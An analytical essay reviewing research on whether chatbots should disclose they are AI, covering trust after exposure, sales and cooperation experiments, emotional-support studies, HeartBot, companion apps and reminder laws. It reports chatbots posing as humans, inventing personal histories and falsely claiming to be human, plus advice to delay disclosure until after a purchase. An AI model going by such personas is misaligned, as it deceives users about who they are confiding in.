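Companies may be more tempted to deny the deception. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Kim and others, in which people watched a job interview with a candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology preserved more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but less when it was dishonesty. However, a newspaper with a transcript of Emma's chat can disprove a denial, and the customer would then know that the shop had lied twice.

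Good behaviour that customers can see is a more promising remedy. The shop can label Emma as an AI and make sure that she answers truthfully when someone asks, and a suspicious customer can check both in a minute. Cursor began labelling its AI support replies after the trouble with Sam. The trust game suggests that such behaviour helps rebuild trust even after a lie, though slowly. But trust was easier to repair in the game than it would be in real life, because participants saw every fair decision, even in rounds they sat out, while a customer who has moved to another shop won't see Emma's new label.

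Little of the research follows people for long enough to show whether they come back. The trust game lasted one session, and McGuire and colleagues' customer study took about five minutes. Chen (2025), in *Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust*, describes research on distrust as fragmented across disciplines, which makes it harder to find an answer in other fields. After a disguised chatbot is exposed, a company could learn more from its own records by comparing the next year's orders from customers who had chatted with the bot and from similar customers who had not. However, a company whose deception has just been in the news has little reason to publish the result.

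## What honest disclosure costs

A shop could avoid most of this trouble by telling customers from the start that Emma is an AI. Many companies hesitate because they expect disclosure to reduce sales and put customers off. In experiments, the loss ranges from four-fifths of sales in one study to nothing measurable in others.

Suppose the customer with the missing parcel had seen the greeting "Hi, I'm Emma, the shop's AI assistant." She doesn't yet know how good this chatbot is, so she judges it by her general opinion of chatbots. She may assume that it knows less than an employee would and doesn't care about her daughter's birthday. She probably also has less sense that somebody is there, which is called social presence. If that sense is part of what makes her trust someone, her trust falls too, and she may write less, ask for a human or leave.

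This can happen even when the chatbot performs just as well. In most experiments on disclosure, both groups get the same service apart from a sentence or two identifying the chatbot. The customer's assumptions may still be reasonable. Emma can't ring the depot, and a customer who guessed that would have demanded her refund instead of waiting a week. The shop might count that early refund as a cost of honesty, although it would be no cost to the customer.

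### Calls from a machine

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, found the largest loss of sales. They studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Leeuwis, in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, reports that the customers had repaid 11 of the 12 instalments on a loan, and that the caller offered to renew it on special terms that expired within 24 hours. Some customers spoke to a human and others to a chatbot with a woman's voice. When the chatbot didn't say what it was, it sold as much as the company's proficient callers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When it said before the conversation that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by 79.7%.

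Leeuwis reports that more than 56% of customers hung up after the disclosure. Those who stayed on the line must have bought roughly half as often as customers who didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, because sales fell by four-fifths and the hang-ups alone would have cut them by only a little over half. Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

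A chatbot's calls cost the company almost nothing, as INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) points out, so customers who learn early in a call that they are talking to a machine may also conclude that it is calling everyone. Some of the people who hung up may have been avoiding a mass sales call, whatever they thought of the machine's knowledge or empathy.

The 79.7% loss is best read as a historical figure, because it comes from tightly scripted calls made when few people had talked to a capable AI. Luo and colleagues found a smaller loss among customers who had used AI before, and such experience is much more common today. The loss may therefore be smaller now, though it could be larger if people have learned to hang up on machines faster.

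A more recent experiment found a much smaller loss. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to different versions of a call from YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. In some versions the chatbot said at the start that it was an AI. In some it used interjections such as "well" and "super", or filler words such as "that, uh", to sound more human. The figures below, from the paper's online appendix, show each version's change in percentage points compared with a plain call from a chatbot that didn't say what it was. Chance could explain the two marked with an asterisk.

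| What the chatbot did | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was an AI | −11.1 | +0.8* |
| Used interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Used filler words | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Used both | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Used both and said it was an AI | +1.8* | +15.0 |

Disclosure alone made about one driver in nine drop out, but it didn't reduce the number interested in the load. The drivers who dropped out were probably mostly people who would have turned the load down anyway. Drivers want to know where the load is going and how much it pays, and in the sample calls several asked "How much?" almost at once. The caller's identity matters less to a driver with an empty truck than to a borrower deciding whether to take on more debt.

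The chatbot that used humanlike speech and said it was an AI got about as many responses as the plain chatbot that didn't disclose this. With humanlike speech, disclosure still lowered responses by 5.5 points, half as much as it did with plain speech.

The humanlike speech may also have made the disclosure less clear. In the sample recordings, the disclosed chatbot introduces itself as "an AI customer service", then says it is the dispatcher, and later promises that the dispatcher will be in touch. A driver who missed the first sentence would have heard what sounded like a slightly hesitant person. Callers who noticed that the hesitation was artificial might resent it, as Woolworths' customers resented Olive's fake typing.

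The people in both experiments hadn't asked for a call and could hang up without losing anything. The customer with the missing parcel opened the chat herself and still needs her parcel after she learns that Emma is an AI, so she is probably less likely to leave than a borrower who has just answered the phone.

### Cooperating with a machine

Honest disclosure can also leave users worse off. Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* describes an experiment that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues published in 2019. In each round of a game, two players simultaneously decide whether to cooperate or betray each other. Both do best in the long run if they keep cooperating, but either can gain a few points by betraying the other.

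A bot that posed as a human persuaded people to cooperate more often than human players did. When it played openly as a bot, it did worse than a human, although its strategy would have earned both players more. At least 150 people played 50 rounds against each version of the bot, long enough to notice that it was a good partner. The researchers told some players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made no difference.

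Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, said that people "just stuck to their prejudice". That may be too harsh, since many people cooperate partly because they would feel bad about cheating another person, and nobody has to feel bad about cheating a program. Whatever the players' reason, both sides clearly lost points in the game. It is less clear whether the borrowers who hung up on the chatbot lost anything, because they may have missed a good offer or escaped a bad one.

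### Ordering from a chatbot

De Cicco, Silva and Palumbo, in *Should a Chatbot Disclose Itself?*, looked at the steps between disclosure and a lost sale, which neither the calls nor the game shows. They had 160 Italians (average age 22) order food through a chatbot. Half first read that an artificial agent would serve them, and the chatbot then told them, "I am a chatbot." This group felt less social presence, trusted the retailer less and had a lower opinion of it. A mediation analysis was consistent with a chain in which disclosure reduces social presence, which reduces trust, which worsens people's opinion of the retailer. Random assignment supports only the first link in that chain.

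De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with a fast-food chatbot in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*. The first has the same number of participants, average age and share of women as the earlier paper, so it appears to be the same experiment rather than a second confirmation. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the company averaged 5.26 without disclosure and 4.81 with it. Attitude to the company fell from 5.35 to 4.35.

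Disclosure barely changed how likely people said they were to buy (5.17 without it, 5.06 with it), and chance could easily explain the difference. De Cicco and colleagues report an indirect loss, because people who trusted the company less were also less inclined to buy. But if a loss in trust doesn't show up in the average intention to buy, a company has little reason to fear it. Their conclusion that transparency "comes at a high cost" for business goes beyond what this experiment shows.

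De Cicco and colleagues also note that disclosure lowered trust even among people who already knew they were dealing with a chatbot. If so, the disclosure mostly reminded these people of something they knew, and it may have brought to mind whatever they disliked about machines.

### A label that people overlook

A reminder works only if people notice it. De Cicco and colleagues left out participants who answered incorrectly when asked whether they had seen a disclosure, so their results describe people who pay attention, which customers often fail to do.

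van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal (2024), in *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots*, asked 194 people to complain to an invented delivery company about a cold, late and wrong pizza. The chatbot introduced itself either as "Sara from Yummy to Eat" or as "Sara, a chatbot from Yummy to Eat", and offered a full refund.

The disclosure had no reliable effect on how humanlike Sara seemed or on social presence. Social presence averaged 5.83 out of 7 with the disclosure and 5.79 without it. Perceived humanness, rated on traits such as "friendly" and "likeable", was also slightly higher with the disclosure, averaging 5.80 compared with 5.68.

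However, only 24% of the people who saw the disclosure could later pick out the greeting they had read, and 55% chose the version without the word "chatbot". We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether people didn't mind the disclosure or didn't notice it. Two-thirds of the undisclosed group also concluded on their own that Sara wasn't human, so the disclosure was news to only a minority. It seemed to reduce the share who thought she was a person from 27% to 14%, but this difference could just about be due to chance.

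The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest negative effect of disclosure. With 194 people, researchers have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, and the fall in trust in De Cicco's first experiment was slightly smaller than that. Van der Goot and colleagues didn't measure trust or purchases, so their results don't directly contradict hers.

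Before the experiment, van der Goot and colleagues interviewed eight people who chatted first with the undisclosed Sara and then with the disclosed one. Those who noticed the disclosure liked it. One said it saved time and energy because there was "no need to be polite" or to write complicated sentences. Another was more impressed by how smoothly Sara wrote once they knew she was a chatbot. Some thought her apologies a little less sincere. But they cared most about the refund, and one said, "She still helped me, even though it's a machine."

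The interviewee who stopped being polite behaved much like Luo's curt customers. Curtness on a sales call may lose the sale, but in a complaint about a cold pizza it just saves the customer some typing. However, De Cicco and colleagues cite an earlier study by Corti and Gillespie in which people tried harder to make themselves understood when they thought they were talking to a human. A chatbot that discloses it is a bot may therefore get shorter and vaguer descriptions of the problem, and then give worse help.

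### Important requests and failures

Sara's customers had little at stake and got what they wanted. In *Trust me, I'm a bot*, Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt varied the stakes and the outcome in two experiments, with 201 and 197 people. Participants imagined moving house and having to tell their electricity supplier, then read a chat with an agent called Leon. In the first experiment, some learned that they would end up on a much more expensive tariff if Leon didn't transfer their contract, which he always did. In the second, little depended on the request, but Leon didn't fulfil it for half of the participants. At the end of the chat, half of the participants in each experiment read that Leon was a chatbot. All participants then rated their trust in him from 1 to 7.

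| What happened | Not told | Told that Leon was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Routine request, solved (first experiment) | 6.33 | 6.26 |
| Important request, solved | 6.56 | 6.10 |
| Routine request, solved (second experiment) | 6.28 | 6.27 |
| Routine request, not solved | 3.55 | 4.06 |

Disclosure made no reliable difference to trust when Leon solved a routine request. It reduced trust by about half a point when the request was important and increased it by about as much when Leon failed. Customers' intention to stay with the supplier rose and fell with trust, so Mozafari and colleagues conclude that disclosure could lose a company customers when requests are important and help it keep them when the chatbot fails.

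The two effects are less certain than the table suggests. Showing that disclosure works differently for important requests requires a reliable difference between its effects on important and other requests, not just a reliable effect in one case and an unreliable one in the other. In both experiments, chance could still explain the difference (*p* = 0.085 and 0.104).

Mozafari and colleagues also broke trust down into competence (whether people thought Leon had the necessary skills), integrity (whether they thought he was honest and fair) and benevolence (whether they thought he made an effort for them). When the request was important, learning that he was a chatbot lowered his competence score the most, from 6.75 to 6.16, even though he had just solved the problem. Perhaps people doubted that a chatbot had really transferred the contract and would have wanted a human to check.

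After a failure, the disclosure left Leon's competence score at about 3.1 but raised his integrity score from 3.77 to 4.58 and his benevolence score by about as much. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that it gave people an explanation for the failure. A person who can't transfer a contract may seem lazy or unwilling, while a chatbot may just be unable to do it. If the shop had told the customer that Emma was a chatbot, she might have forgiven Emma more quickly for not finding the parcel.

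A study of hotel-booking chatbots reported by Texas A&M had similar results. Taheri's team surveyed 340 adults in Britain who had booked hotels through chatbots, and measured how "creepy" they found them. Inaccurate answers had the strongest link with creepiness, more than four times that of a lack of credibility. When a chatbot identified itself as an AI at the start, inaccurate answers caused less discomfort, apparently because users blamed the limits of AI and not deliberate deception. But disclosure increased the discomfort users felt when a chatbot didn't seem credible, because knowing it was a machine made them more alert to deceit.

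Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI may therefore make customers more forgiving of its mistakes, but not of its deception. If Emma says it is an AI, a customer may overlook a wrong delivery date, but the disclosure makes a later claim to have driven to the depot look worse. This was a survey, not an experiment, so people who remembered a disclosure may have used better chatbots or been more forgiving to begin with.

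These effects are all small compared with the effect of completing the task. Leon's failure reduced trust by about two and a half points on average, roughly five times as much as disclosure did when the request was important.

### Before, during or after the conversation

Companies can lose fewer sales to disclosure by choosing when to make it, but some of the choices that best protect sales are hardly honest. Luo and colleagues also had the chatbot disclose later in the call that it was a chatbot. According to Leeuwis, it sold almost as much as the proficient callers when it disclosed after the customer had decided, but less when it disclosed at the end of the conversation. Leeuwis therefore advises companies to disclose after the decision.

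Delaying disclosure until after the conversation protects the sale because the customer learns the truth too late to act on it. A borrower who would never have renewed a loan with a machine has already renewed it. The customer at least hears it from the company and not from a newspaper, but still made the decision without knowing they were talking to a chatbot.

The researchers behind the cooperation game proposed asking the public for general permission to deceive people about a bot's identity, since asking before each conversation would reveal the deception. Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that people should at least be able to find out afterwards. She added that when she calls customer service with a simple question, "I just want to get my answer."

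De Cicco and colleagues found that early disclosure can leave trust and purchase intentions almost unchanged. In their third experiment, 214 people ordered from the fast-food chatbot. Trust in the company averaged 5.26 with no disclosure, 5.25 when a separate page identified the chatbot before the chat began, and 3.82 when the chatbot identified itself during the chat. Purchase intentions averaged 5.32, 5.42 and 3.94, respectively.

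This seems to contradict Luo and colleagues, whose chatbot did badly when it disclosed its identity at the beginning, but the settings differ. A borrower who hears "I'm a chatbot" in an unexpected call can hang up, while somebody who has come to order a pizza clicks past the notice and orders. De Cicco and colleagues compare the notice to the cookie requests that people accept automatically. It is somewhat worrying that the notice may not put people off because they give it so little thought, although nearly all of these participants reported seeing it.

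The experiment also changed the wording of the disclosure along with its timing. The notice before the chat described "a chatbot supported by artificial intelligence". During the chat, the bot called itself "a programmed textbot" and later thanked the customer for ordering with "the chatbot Pizzabot". The second group therefore read a less flattering description more than once. Trust might have fallen much less if the chatbot had said halfway through that it was supported by artificial intelligence.

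The loss occurred only among people who scored high on what De Cicco and colleagues call speciesism, a belief that humans are superior to non-human agents. Some questions on their scale measure something simpler, such as whether people can't stand being served by non-human agents. Unsurprisingly, people who dislike chatbots react badly when one keeps reminding them what it is. The finding is still useful to companies because it suggests that disclosure causes a loss among only some customers, who may be happier with an easy way to reach a human.

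### Choosing the words

The word "chatbot" after a name evidently isn't a clear enough disclosure for people to notice. Van der Goot and colleagues suggest testing longer disclosures, repeated ones and other words, since only some users call these programs chatbots. But if repetition also lowers trust, as it may have done with Pizzabot, the disclosures that seem to lower trust least in experiments may be the ones that inform the fewest people.

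A company can also say what its chatbot does well or badly. Van der Goot and colleagues describe another experiment by Mozafari's team, in which disclosure again reduced trust, but less so when the chatbot added selected information about its expertise or its weaknesses. Emma, for example, could say, "I'm an AI assistant. I can track parcels and start refunds, but I can't ring the depot." The customer would then know what to expect, and knowing that Emma couldn't ring the depot would alone have saved the customer a week.

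Users who ask whether they are talking to a machine react well to a plain answer. Gros and colleagues found that "I am a chatbot" scored 5.8 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.4 for ordinary small talk. It also scored higher than the denial and the evasive answers they tested. They had expected a fuller answer to do better still, so they tried adding who made the chatbot, what it was for and how to report a problem. Trustworthiness stayed between 5.8 and 6.1 whatever they added, and the small differences could be due to chance.

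The additions made the answer seem friendlier. "I am a chatbot" alone scored 4.7 for friendliness, and the longer versions scored between 5.2 and 5.5. A company can therefore say who runs the chatbot and where to complain without losing trust, and sound less abrupt.

These raters were only onlookers, and the disclosure came in answer to a question. The borrowers Luo's chatbot called hadn't asked. Disclosure may do less harm when it answers a question than when it opens a conversation, because the person who asks already has doubts and wants them settled. No experiment seems to have compared the two directly.

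De Cicco's second experiment, with 231 people, used either a plain chatbot or a chatty one with emojis, animated pictures and informal language. Disclosure reduced trust in the company from 5.35 to 4.23 when the chatbot was plain. When it was chatty, trust averaged 5.03 without disclosure and 5.23 with it, a difference that chance could explain. Like the truck drivers' calls, this suggests that a warm manner can offset the loss of trust caused by disclosure.

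A shop can therefore keep Emma friendly and still label it as an AI. Babel and colleagues recommend this combination for most uses.

### Less human but not less trusted

Companies worry that a chatbot that seems less human will also seem less trustworthy. The early account by De Cicco and colleagues, in which disclosure lowers trust by lowering social presence, supports this fear, but their second experiment fits that account poorly. In that experiment, disclosure reduced average trust from 5.19 to 4.68 but had no reliable effect on social presence. The chatty style raised average social presence from 3.27 to 5.21 but had no reliable effect on trust overall. It raised trust in the disclosed chatbot and had no measurable effect on trust in the undisclosed one.

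In other studies, too, trust didn't always follow how human or friendly a chatbot seemed. People who talked to Sam and D12 thought Sam was more able to feel and act, but trusted both about equally. Raters in Gros and colleagues' study found "I am a chatbot" less friendly than ordinary small talk but more trustworthy. And after a failure, people trusted Leon more when they learned that he wasn't a person.

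The reason may be that people trust chatbots and humans for different things. A customer can trust a chatbot to give her the right tracking number because it reads directly from the shop's records, whether or not she feels that it likes her. She may want a human to decide whether she deserves an exception to the refund policy, because that takes judgement and some sympathy. Disclosure would then make her trust Emma less with the refund request than with the tracking number.

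The shop would therefore learn more about what it loses by being honest if it asked customers whether they believed what Emma told them, and checked whether they came back, than if it asked how human or warm she seems. If her score for warmth or humanness drops after the shop adds a label, customers may still be getting their refunds and placing new orders. Warmth matters more when it is part of what people came for, as it often is when they turn to a chatbot for comfort.

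## When the conversation is personal

Learning that a reply came from a chatbot doesn't make a tracking number less useful, but it may take away the comfort someone got from a personal conversation. Suppose a man whose marriage has just ended writes to an online support service late at night. "Daniel" replies that he went through a divorce himself and still remembers how quiet the flat was. The man feels better, partly because he thinks somebody who knows this kind of loneliness took the trouble to answer. If he then learns that Daniel is a chatbot and never went through a divorce, he may look back on the whole exchange differently.

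A human label should therefore benefit Daniel's deployer more than Emma's, and discovering that the label is false should do more harm in his case. Researchers have run good experiments on the label's benefits but know much less about that harm.

### Making friends with a stranger

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students in Germany get to know a stranger online. Each student answered eight questions, reading the partner's answer to each one before going on. Some students got small-talk questions, while others got "deep talk" questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship.

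Either a student in a laboratory or Google's language model PaLM 2 had written the partner's answers in advance. PaLM 2 wrote its answers in February 2024 for characters it invented. A fake waiting room and random pauses made the exchange seem live. At the end, participants showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures, each showing two circles with a different amount of overlap.

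| Conversation | Partner introduced as | Human-written answers | AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk | Human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Deep talk | AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

The figures in the last row follow from the overall averages in the paper. When everyone believed the partner was human, the AI's answers in deep talk produced about 0.36 standard deviations more closeness than the students' answers. The AI scored lower in small talk, but chance could explain that difference.

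The AI probably did better because it revealed more. Software counted words about the self, emotions and other people, and the AI's deep-talk answers scored 38, compared with 32 for the students' answers. Participants felt closer to partners who scored higher. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back with strangers because a listener may react badly or misuse what they say, whereas a language model doesn't face these risks. The comparison used only six AI characters and six people, so a few reserved students could have widened the gap.

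The AI also invented the personal details it shared. A character's most treasured memory never happened, just as Daniel never had a divorce. If participants learned the truth, they would have to stop believing the self-disclosure that made them feel close.

Introducing the partner as an AI lowered closeness after deep talk from 4.17 to 3.72, averaged over both kinds of answers. This is a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants also wrote less, averaging 182 words instead of 198, much as people in the 22-person study wrote less to D12 than to Sam. Closeness still rose during the conversation, by about 1.0 point when participants thought the partner was an AI and by 1.2 when they thought it was human. More than half of the final gap was already there before the deep questions began.

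The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is more than the data can support. The AI label seems to have lowered the scores of the AI's answers by about 0.7 points and those of the students' answers by about 0.2, but chance could explain the difference between the two drops (*p* = 0.155).

Neither kind of partner reacted to what the participants wrote, because all the answers were prepared in advance. A real chatbot can ask about a user's divorce and remember the children's names, so people might feel closer to it than participants felt to these partners and have more to regret.

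### Feeling heard

Someone in distress usually wants to feel understood more than to make a friend. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave each participant a reply from an AI or a human and told them, truthfully or not, which had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the humans' replies, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. According to USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, the two effects roughly cancelled out. People also felt uneasy when they learned that a sympathetic reply came from an AI, although those who liked AI penalised the reply less.

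*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that, in these results, people felt equally heard by the chatbot and the human writers when both kinds of reply were correctly labelled. Chatbot replies falsely labelled as human did better than either. The human writers were untrained strangers, so the results don't show how the chatbot would compare with a counsellor or an old friend.

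People may find a reply less comforting if they merely suspect that AI was involved. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers assigned the author labels at random. People found the replies labelled as human more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected that the supposed human had edited them with AI. The suspicion may have made the replies seem less empathetic, or replies that sounded hollow may have caused the suspicion. If suspicion does reduce comfort, the Indian helpline's clients who mistook a real counsellor for an AI got less of the help they had come for.

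In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice that they believed came from a human, an AI, or a human and an AI together. They rated the "human" advice as more empathetic than the "AI" advice (*d* = 0.27), and the joint advice as no more empathetic than the "AI" advice. People might therefore find a service that truthfully says its counsellors use AI no more empathetic than one that has no counsellors.

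Knowing that the listener is an AI can also help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 American adults, of support after minor unpleasant experiences, such as a rude remark. People feared judgement less when the support came from an AI, and this improved how they felt. They also found the AI more empathetic than they had expected. A man who is ashamed of how his marriage ended might tell a chatbot labelled as an AI things he would keep from Daniel, so the human persona would be a drawback for him.

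These findings can be reconciled with Yin's. A machine's reply can exceed someone's low expectations and still leave them feeling less heard than the same words from a person would. Shame also matters more in some conversations than in others. Raveendhran and Foulk studied only small slights and measured the immediate effects, and they don't claim that the results extend to serious distress.

### Who takes a health chatbot for a person

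In these experiments, researchers told people who was writing, but outside the laboratory users often have to work it out. *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* (Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial in which 92 American women exchanged text messages with a chatbot about heart attacks. The chatbot introduced itself as HeartBot but didn't say it was an AI. Later, 31 of the women (34%) said they thought they had been texting a human.

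HeartBot sent messages that researchers had written by hand, including some expressions of empathy, rather than text from an advanced language model. The average conversation took 13 minutes. A third of the women didn't realize HeartBot was a chatbot, even though its name ended in "Bot".

Age, education, earlier use of chatbots and attitude to AI didn't reliably predict which women would take HeartBot for a human. Of those who did, 55% had used a chatbot before, compared with 59% of the others. The only reliable predictor was how natural and humanlike the women found the messages. Each extra point on a 7-point scale multiplied the odds of the mistake by about 2.4, which would raise a 25% chance to about 44%.

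That result is less informative than it seems, because a woman who believes she texted a nurse will naturally describe the texts as humanlike. The survey came four to six weeks after the conversation, so some women may have been guessing from a faint memory. With only 92 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of age or experience. Still, the study suggests that deployers can't rely on experienced users to recognise an undisclosed chatbot.

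Suzuki and colleagues recommend telling users explicitly and repeatedly what a health chatbot is and what it can't do. A woman who believes a nurse is reading her messages might describe chest pain and wait for the nurse to act. HeartBot's opening message told people to call 911 in an emergency, but she could still rely on the mistaken belief that a nurse had assessed her symptoms.

### Learning who wrote the message

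The survey didn't ask the 31 women how they felt about being wrong, and this gap is typical. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) found 101 articles on the ethics of chatbots as therapists. Of these, 24 discussed deception or making chatbots seem human, but only 11 of the 101 used empirical methods on any subject. Kleinert and colleagues emailed their participants the truth two weeks after data collection ended, and report no reactions. The volunteer in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* who lost a "new friend" is one of the few people whose response to such a discovery is on record.

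People often cite Koko as a case of users rejecting comfort once they knew its source. Koko is an online service where people ask one another for emotional support. For a few days in October 2022, it let helpers use GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to draft replies that they could edit, send or reject. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that people rated these messages higher than those written by humans alone, but that the approach "didn't work" once people knew a machine had helped write them. He added that simulated empathy "feels weird, empty", as Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reports.

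Morris later gave a different account in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, saying that the "people" for whom it didn't work were himself and his team. He said Koko's users had known about the AI because the service explained it when they joined and each message carried a note that the helper had written it with "Koko Bot". The angry reactions came from people on Twitter who had read his posts, so the case provides no evidence that Koko's users felt deceived.

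If Morris's second account is right, users responded very well to some 30,000 AI-assisted messages despite the note. That would be encouraging for honest services, but the account is a founder's description of his own product during a scandal. Gizmodo raised doubts about how well Koko had informed its users, and people overlook short notes, as the customers who met "Sara, a chatbot" did. Morris knew about the AI from the start, yet the messages lost their appeal for him as he learned to recognise their formula. Some of the disappointment people feel after discovering a chatbot may therefore come from noticing how repetitive the comfort was.

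Attachment could make discovering a deception worse, and one small study seems to support this. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) had 14 people aged 61 to 90 meet the robot Pepper eight times over four weeks in two retirement villages, where it told them about the wonders of the ancient and modern world. For ten of them, Pepper displayed emotions through its voice and movements in half of the sessions. Afterwards, the researchers explained that a robot deceives people when it displays emotions that may give them a wrong idea of its abilities, and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive.

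Three of the 14 people (21%) said yes. All three had medium or high attachment to Pepper, and they included both highly attached people. But nine of the 14 had at least medium attachment, so three people chosen at random would all come from that group about 23% of the time. Three people chosen at random would include both highly attached people only about 3% of the time. That is more suggestive, though striking patterns are easy to find after the fact in so few people.

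The three people who called Pepper's displays of emotion deceptive didn't mind them. They thought Pepper would otherwise have been too machinelike and unpleasant to talk to. Most of the others rejected the word "deceptive" because they saw Pepper as a machine. Because the question was about displays of emotion, and nobody could have mistaken Pepper for a person, the study doesn't show how attached people react when a supposed human turns out to be a chatbot. It does suggest that people can call something deceptive and still want it to continue.

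### Companions that claim to be real

People who use a companion app normally know that it runs on AI, so a companion that says "I'm real" contradicts what they know. The sentence may mean that a human is typing, which is a false claim to be human. It may instead mean that the AI has feelings, which the user cannot check, or only that the relationship matters, which many users would accept.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) recounts how Google's language model LaMDA wrote to Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, in 2022, "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." An AI label would not have helped Lemoine, because he already knew that LaMDA was an AI. He wrongly concluded from what it told him about itself that it was sentient.

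Companions can encourage such beliefs without stating them outright. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said their AI companions often expressed needs, which made the users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Another participant said that after she confided her fear of still being single at college, her companion suddenly seemed "more like a person" than a tool. She still knew it was an AI, but she had begun to treat it like one.

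Users can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it isn't human. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes users who felt obliged to protect their companion's "memories" even though they didn't consider it real. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers asked people each week for a month how sad they felt when their conversations with an AI ended. Their sadness increased by about two percentage points a week, and faster when the AI was designed to seek a relationship. The researchers note that growing attachment isn't necessarily a bad sign, since it also grows in healthy friendships.

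Companion users do get hurt, but they describe it differently than Emma's customer would. Two participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) expressed hurt without accusing anyone of lying. One, upset by replies about his problems with his wife, told his companion, "I feel like you're not listening, and I'm completely heartbroken," a complaint one might make to a partner. The other knew the companion was an AI and felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else.

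### Reminding people of what they know

Lawmakers have nevertheless begun to require reminders. A New York law requires companion platforms to state at least once every three hours that the companion isn't human and "is unable to feel human emotion", according to *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026). California passed a similar law in October 2025 that focuses more narrowly on minors. Both laws are based on the idea that people will depend less on a chatbot if they remember it isn't human.

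Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, dispute this in an opinion paper from February 2026. They argue that several studies show people in relationships with chatbots know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, they warn that isolated people may feel more alone when reminded that their only support isn't a person. They describe a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot but are also sad that it is artificial. They fear that, in the worst case, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who longs to join the companion in its world.

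They also suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment, since people confide in chatbots partly because they expect no judgement from a machine, and confiding makes them feel closer. Raveendhran and Foulk's results support the claim that people confide partly for this reason. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that reminders are useless because users already know they're talking to a machine. If users learn nothing new from a reminder, it shouldn't make them confide more either. Both claims could be true only if a reminder brings the fact to mind when users weren't thinking about it, and in that case it might also make some of them more cautious.

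The case against reminders also assumes that users already know they are talking to a chatbot. The first reminder would have told the women who thought HeartBot was human something they didn't know. Krook, who doubts that disclosure prevents emotional bonds, cites a study in which some users took a chatbot for a human even after it had identified itself. A platform can't easily tell such users from those who know and would rather not be reminded.

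No experiment has settled the matter. Kleinert's AI label slightly reduced closeness, but students saw it before a single conversation with a stranger. That is different from seeing a notice every three hours during a relationship of many months. A better test would randomly assign established companion users to different reminder schedules and wordings, then track their loneliness, distress and dependence for months. Researchers would need to help anyone who became distressed and stop sending that person reminders.

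In the meantime, the wording seems easier to improve than the timing. New York's notice corrects users who may think the chatbot is human, but it also tells a grieving person that their companion feels nothing for them. A platform could make clear at the start, and whenever someone asks, that they are talking to a chatbot, without repeating the statement about feelings during a crisis. New York's rule doesn't allow this. Laestadius wants researchers to find out when platforms should send reminders and when they should pause them.

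### When someone who knew can still feel deceived

Suppose the man who wrote to Daniel later signs up for an app that openly sells AI companions. He creates "Clara", who tells him that she burnt her dinner. Nobody has deceived him, because he asked for a fictional character and the dinner is part of the fiction. Daniel's divorce was a lie because the man hadn't agreed to a fiction.

One night he stops playing and asks Clara whether a person at the company ever reads or writes her messages. If she replies, "Of course, I'm as human as you are," he has received a false answer to a sincere question. His agreement to the story about dinner doesn't cover that answer. Gausen and colleagues' distinction between questions about identity and questions about a role helps here, but he might ask "Are you real?" both in the game and outside it. Staying in character may mislead someone who has begun to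 doubt what he knows, which seems worse than spoiling a scene by breaking character unnecessarily. An app could make both mistakes rarer by giving users an obvious way to step outside the story.

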